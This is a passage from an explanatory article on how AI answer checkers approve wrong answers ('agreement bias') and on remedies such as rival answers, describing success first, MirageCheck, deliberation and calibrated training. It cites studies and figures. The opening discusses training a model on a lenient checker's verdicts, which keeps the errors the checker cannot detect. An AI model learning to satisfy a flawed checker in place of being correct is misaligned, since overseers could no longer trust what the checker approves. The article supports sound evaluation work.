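The study is narrow, with its main result coming from one small model. The checkers were simple programs that compared final answers with known correct ones, not language models running confirming checks. Their errors depended partly on notation, and the correlation in errors was near zero for answers with units but 0.69 for answers with square roots. Xin didn't separate the effect of notation from differences in question difficulty, which can also produce correlated errors. Xin also didn't train a model on the verdicts.

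*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes how repeated training on a checker's verdicts removes the errors the checker can detect and keeps the others, because the model learns from what the checker approves, whether or not it is true. Suppose the lenient checker always gives the same verdict on a particular mistake, and training corrects all 12 wrong answers that the checker rejects in a set of 100. The solver's accuracy rises from 60% to 72%, but the checker approves all 28 remaining errors. The answers it approves are then right 71% of the time, slightly below the solver's overall accuracy.

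## What can be asked of a checker instead of confirmation?

A loop or training run that relies on a confirming check preserves any errors that pass it. The same checker can do better if, before giving a verdict, it has to produce something that could count against the top answer, such as a rival answer, a description of what success would look like, a measurement or an objection.

### Weighing rival answers

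Psychologists have found that people judge their own answers more accurately when they think of reasons against them. In 1980 Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people general-knowledge questions with two options. After choosing, some participants wrote down a reason that supported their choice, some a reason that contradicted it, and some one of each. Only writing a contradicting reason brought confidence closer to accuracy, presumably because people had already thought of the supporting reasons.

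Telling people to be fair may not remove their bias. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies with opposite findings. Participants asked to be unbiased still rated the study they agreed with as better. The bias largely disappeared among participants who asked themselves whether they would have judged a study's methods the same way if it had found the opposite.

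For a language model, the simplest version is top-K prompting, which asks for the K best answers and a probability for each. If a solver lists Sydney at 48% and Canberra at 41%, the list shows a close second choice that the question "Is it Sydney?" leaves out. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four prompts, including one that asked for five answers, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. They found that the choice of prompt mattered much less for these reasoning models than for earlier models. The reasoning models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. A list also can't help if the right answer isn't on it, or if the solver fills the lower places with filler.

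Another version shows the checker a claim and its negation and asks which is more plausible. Junias and Pacheco (2026), in *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition*, tested models on pairs such as whether you would or wouldn't use chalk to write on a whiteboard. In principle, a habit of saying yes can't favour either statement, although a habit of picking the first one can. This worked better than judging a single statement as true or false for Llama-3.1-8B, but the true/false question was competitive for Ministral-8B and Llama-3.3-70B.

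The paired scores were still overconfident, but comparing answers helped correct them. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to known outcomes, reduced the Brier score on everyday-knowledge questions from 0.192 to 0.168. A correction that also used each answer's rank among the other answers to the same question reduced it to 0.146. On reading questions, adding rank helped only slightly, reducing the Brier score from 0.149 to 0.145.

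#### Scoring many solutions together

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, trained a small network to score up to 64 solutions at once. The network takes as input the solver's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers a model computes internally as it writes. The main solver was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 that worked on mathematics problems.

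The researchers also trained the same network to score one solution at a time. It then did no better than a simpler single-solution scorer, so the advantage came from scoring the solutions together. On AIME, scoring 64 solutions jointly gave roughly half the Brier score of the simpler scorer. On AMC12, another mathematics competition, choosing the highest-scored of 64 solutions gave 58.7% accuracy, compared with 55.2% for the best alternative.

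The network does more than count votes. On one problem, the simpler scorer gave its highest score to the only correct solution of 16, but adding up the scores of matching answers ranked it below wrong answers that more solutions shared. When Kim and colleagues replaced the information about which answers matched with coin flips, in both training and testing, the joint scorer's accuracy on a hard benchmark fell only from 34.8% to 33.6%.

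Scoring 16 solutions takes about six milliseconds, but the solver must generate them first, and clear gains began only at 16 solutions. The method also needs training data and access to the solver's internals, which rules out most closed models.

### Describing success before seeing the result

Checking an AI agent's work often means confirming an answer on a larger scale. The checker sees a task, such as buying the cheapest phone case in a web shop, and a record of the agent's actions and screenshots, then judges whether the agent succeeded. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) found that models approved too many failed attempts, and named this tendency agreement bias.

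Self-grounded verification, their remedy, has two steps. The checker first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a good attempt would involve. It then judges the full record with that description in its prompt. For the phone case, the description might include sorting by price, so an agent that buys the first search result would no longer look successful just because a phone case is in the basket.

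The researchers tested this on about 1,300 attempts at web and desktop tasks. The likelihood ratios below follow from the published rates.

| Checker | Wrong attempts approved | Correct attempts approved | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60% → 35% | 96% → 92% | 1.6 → 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56% → 46% | 92% → 89% | 1.6 → 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% → 24% | 94% → 88% | 2.1 → 3.7 |
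| GPT-5 | 22% → 13% | 86% → 85% | 3.9 → 6.5 |

False acceptance fell for all 14 model configurations, by 8 to 25 percentage points. The stricter checker also rejected some runs that the benchmark counts as successful, though it is debatable whether all of these rejections were mistakes. For example, the benchmark counts an agent as successful if it picks the first search result and that happens to be the cheapest, while the checker rejects the agent for never comparing prices.

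Other remedies helped less. Majority voting barely changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts on web tasks, because a single verdict on a failed attempt was right only about half the time. On the same tasks, offering "partial success" as a third verdict and counting it as failure cut false acceptance from 64% to 53% without reducing true acceptance, but this made little difference on desktop tasks.

Recalibrating the scores didn't solve the problem either. Like temperature scaling, Platt scaling can't separate failed attempts from successful ones when both received the same high score.

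The better verdicts also helped the agent more while it worked. On the web tasks, the agent succeeded 45% of the time alone, 46% with an ordinary checker and 54% with the two-step checker. The ordinary checker raised token use to 1.5 times what the agent used alone, and the two-step checker raised it to 2.2 times.

The first step helps most when a model can list what success requires without already having the answer. It can do this for a shopping task, but the only useful description of a railway station's opening date is the date itself. The method also depends on the checker interpreting the evidence correctly. When Jin and colleagues adapted it to medical images, average false acceptance across their six small models fell from 71% to 59%, but for Phi-4-Multimodal it rose from 46% to 58%.

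### Testing the point on which two answers differ

MirageCheck, the method that Jin and colleagues built after their audit, starts with an answer that an ordinary check has approved. The model then answers the question again without seeing the first answer, to produce an alternative. MirageCheck uses the alternative only to help decide what to look for in the image, not as a vote on which answer is correct.

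Suppose the question is where the cloudy patch is on a chest X-ray. The approved answer is "left lung" and the rival is "right lung". The check has three stages, each in a fresh conversation with the same model.

1. Contrast sees both answers but not the image. It writes a neutral question that would separate them, such as "Is the patch on the same side as the tip of the heart?"
2. Measure sees the image and this question but neither answer. It reports that the patch is on the opposite side.
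3. Bind sees the report and the two answers in random order, without being told which one the check had approved. The tip of the heart normally points left, so the report supports "right lung", and the system withdraws its approval.

The separation matters because knowing the proposed answer may bias a model's observations toward it. When Jin and colleagues showed both answers to the model at the Measure stage, false acceptance rose by 3 points. Revealing the approved answer at the Bind stage made a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

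#### From the probe to the full method

An earlier probe tested the same idea. When a blind answer disagreed with an approved one, the model measured the smallest visual difference between them, and the result decided whether the approval stood. The probe withdrew approval from 23.9% of the wrong answers and 12.1% of the correct ones. The odds that an answer was right therefore fell by roughly half if its approval was withdrawn, and rose by only about 16% if the approval stood.

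The full method was much stricter. Its false acceptance rate, averaged by model, was 14.6 points lower than that of self-grounded verification, the strongest other method tested. The difference is 19.4 points when calculated from the paper's averages by dataset. The table uses the averages by model, and its true acceptance rates and likelihood ratios are calculated from them.

| Method | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved | Likelihood ratio |
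|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming check | 71% | 81% | 1.15 |
| Self-grounded verification | 59% | 74% | 1.24 |
| MirageCheck | 45% | 64% | 1.44 |

An approval from MirageCheck is still weak evidence, despite the large fall in false acceptance. If the solver is right 60% of the time, an answer approved by the ordinary check has a 63% chance of being right, and one approved by MirageCheck has a 68% chance. MirageCheck also rejects over a third of correct answers. On MedXpert-QA, the set of expert-level questions, its balanced accuracy was 51.8%, no better than the ordinary check's 52.0%.

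MirageCheck raised balanced accuracy on PMC-VQA from 56.4% to 64.2%. Withdrawing the same number of approvals at random lowered it to 55.3%, so the improvement isn't just a result of rejecting more answers. Extra model calls don't explain it either. MirageCheck used about nine requests per answer, and in a comparison on two datasets it approved 56% of wrong answers, while a majority vote over nine ordinary checks approved 76%.

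On PMC-VQA, MirageCheck lowered false acceptance by 32 points, about four times as much as withdrawing approval whenever the blind answer disagreed. It must therefore have withdrawn many approvals that the simpler rule would have left in place. This is puzzling because blind re-solving usually repeats the original error, so it should rarely produce a useful rival. The paper describes the rival only as a fresh answer to the same question, which doesn't explain the difference.

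### Questioning the reasoning

A checker can also make the solver defend its answer. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) introduced prover-verifier deliberation, in which the solver breaks its argument into three to five claims. The checker accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim, and the solver replies. The system trusts an answer only if the checker accepts it and the solver never changes it.

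In one exchange, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the correct design for a test to detect a retrovirus. It also claimed that the virus's RNA must be copied into DNA before sequencing. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model acting as the checker, objected that modern machines can read RNA directly. Sonnet conceded this but argued that copying was the standard method for clinical tests, and Haiku accepted this argument. The objection exposed an overstatement but didn't change the answer.

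The table shows results on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

| Questions | Solver and checker | Answers trusted | Right among trusted | Right among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPQA | The same, with a stricter prompt | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
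| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| HLE | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| HLE | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

Trusted answers were often right partly because the solvers were strong. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, even 91% of the answers the system didn't trust were right. With Sonnet and the standard prompt, the system still trusted about half of the wrong answers.

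Plain repetition had higher precision. All eight samples from Sonnet agreed on 72% of the GPQA questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. But the standard dialogue used about three calls instead of eight, and the two methods made partly different mistakes. All eight samples agreed on 12 wrong answers, and the dialogue left 8 of those unmarked as trusted. When the samples all agreed and the dialogue also marked the answer as trusted, 96.3% of answers were right, but this covered only 54% of the questions. The figures also vary between runs. In another set in the paper's appendix, the standard dialogue marked 54.5% of answers as trusted, and 93.5% of those were right.

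#### Confident false beliefs

A challenge such as "How does this step follow?" can expose a gap in an argument even if the checker doesn't know the answer. It works less well when the solver sincerely believes something false, because the solver can then defend it consistently, and the checker needs to know the relevant fact to see the problem.

Sedoc and colleagues see this in the results for GPT-5.4, where trusted answers were right more often than the rest by 46 percentage points in chemistry but only 10 in physics. They suggest that chemistry errors more often involve faulty steps, while physics errors depend on knowledge. But even the physics answers the system didn't trust were right about 88% of the time. That left few errors to catch, so the comparison gives little evidence about which kind is harder to detect.

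The results on HLE are clearer evidence that the checker's knowledge matters. When Haiku checked Sonnet, the trusted answers were right *less* often than the others. Sedoc and colleagues explain that Haiku challenged answers it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. With GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, trusted answers were again right more often, except in engineering, which had only 25 questions.

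Rechecking the solver's reasoning can have mixed effects even without a dialogue. Mei and colleagues asked reasoning models to look for flaws in their earlier reasoning and then state their confidence in the original answer. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Training the checker to give honest ratings

Prompting relies on the judgment a model already has, but training can change that judgment. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen3-8B to compare two solutions to a problem, explain its judgment and rate each solution from 0 to 10. Before training, the model gave nearly every solution a 10, though only about half of those were correct.

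The reward penalizes unjustified certainty. A rating $v$ becomes a probability $\hat p = 0.1 + 0.08v$, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. The checker's reward is $\log \hat p$ if the solution is correct and $\log(1-\hat p)$ if it is wrong. A rating of 10 earns $-0.11$ for a correct solution and $-2.30$ for a wrong one, while a rating of 5 earns $-0.69$ either way. If the checker gives a solution an even chance of being correct, its expected reward is $-1.20$ for a rating of 10 and $-0.69$ for a rating of 5, so a rating of 5 is the better choice.

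Under this rule, the best rating is 7.5 for a 70% chance and 10 for any chance of 90% or more. The ratings therefore don't exactly match percentages, even when the checker is honest.

After training on mathematics and programming problems, the checker gave ratings that spread across the scale and followed the actual share of correct solutions much more closely. It also became better at recognising when both solutions were wrong. This is useful because Qwen3-8B tended to repeat the same wrong answer on problems it failed in all 16 attempts, so a vote would select that answer.

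The effect on final answers was modest. When models used the checker's comments to write a new solution, GPT-OSS-20B improved from 65% to 71% on AIME 2025, but Qwen3-8B improved only from 67% to 68%. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B fell from 77% to 76%. With Qwen3-32B as the solver, resampling with the checker reached 77% on AIME 2025 using three quarters of the tokens that voting used.

Training requires many solutions whose correctness is already known. Garg and colleagues removed proofs, ambiguous questions and mathematics problems without a single numerical answer, so their results don't show whether the ratings would stay calibrated on history, law or medical images.

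### Bringing in outside evidence

All these methods can fail when no participant in the conversation has the relevant fact. Outside evidence can supply it, but this is easier for some subjects than for others.

In mathematics, a checker can often produce evidence by running a program or substituting numbers. A reader can also test a written solution by checking that each line follows from the one before. But an explanation of why a station opened in 1887 may add claims about the railway company and the town that each need their own source. A longer explanation can make a factual answer sound more convincing without making it easier to check.

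For facts, the checker has to find a source that settles the disputed detail. A sensible search for the station's opening date would leave 1887 out of the query, since naming the year favours pages that mention it. But web access alone isn't enough, as the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment showed.

The best evidence often comes from the system that the answer is about. In the web tasks that Andrade and colleagues used, scripts could inspect the website's state directly, for example to see what an agent had bought. When these scripts judged each attempt and the agent tried again, its success rate rose by up to 21 points over three rounds. Self-grounded verification produced about half that gain, and the ordinary checker produced very little. The scripts give reliable feedback, but someone has to write one for every task.

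Such tools make mistakes too. Andrade and colleagues had to correct wrong annotations and faulty text matching in the scripts. Garg and colleagues found that Math-Verify, a program for comparing mathematical answers, returned "False" when it ran into an internal error, so its own failure looked like a wrong answer.

### When is the plain check enough?

A confirming check takes one short call and is sometimes all a system needs. It suits answers that the checker can test directly, such as a completed Sudoku grid, provided it actually tests them. It can also be enough for deciding which answers to send to a person, where a modest likelihood ratio still helps. GPT-5's ordinary check of web and desktop tasks had a ratio of 3.9 without any remedy, higher than several weaker models reached with a remedy. A confirming check also suits questions with several correct answers.

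In each case, the developer should measure false acceptance on the same solver's answers to the same kind of question, using examples where the correct answer is known. If false acceptance is high, the table lists options to try next.

| What the checker does | Cost beyond the top answer | Measured result | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms the top answer | One short call | False acceptance of 71% for six small models on medical images (Jin and colleagues) and 22% for GPT-5 on web and desktop tasks (Andrade and colleagues) | Direct tests, and sorting answers for human review |
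| Lists several answers with probabilities | A longer reply | Prompt choice mattered little for four reasoning models (Mei and colleagues) | Short answers with a few plausible rivals |
| Chooses between a claim and its negation | One call per claim | Best for Llama-3.1-8B, but no clear advantage for two other models (Junias and Pacheco) | Checkers that say yes too readily |
| Scores many solutions together | At least 16 solutions, training and access to internals | Brier score roughly halved on AIME (Kim and colleagues) | Mathematics systems that already sample heavily |
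| Describes success first | One extra call before the verdict | False acceptance 8–25 points lower (Andrade and colleagues) | Tasks with requirements that the checker can state in advance |
| Measures the disputed detail | About nine calls | False acceptance down from 71% to 45%, and true acceptance from 81% to 64% (Jin and colleagues) | Visible details, where false approvals cost more than false rejections |
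| Challenges the reasoning | About two to five calls | 84–98% of trusted answers right on GPQA, but a reversed signal for one pair on HLE (Sedoc and colleagues) | Arguments in a field that the checker knows |
| Gives trained ratings | Labelled solutions and training | Ratings much closer to actual accuracy (Garg and colleagues) | Mathematics and programming |
| Uses outside evidence | A program, a search or access to the system concerned | Up to 21 points more success with scripts that inspect the website (Andrade and colleagues) | Questions that a tool or source can settle |
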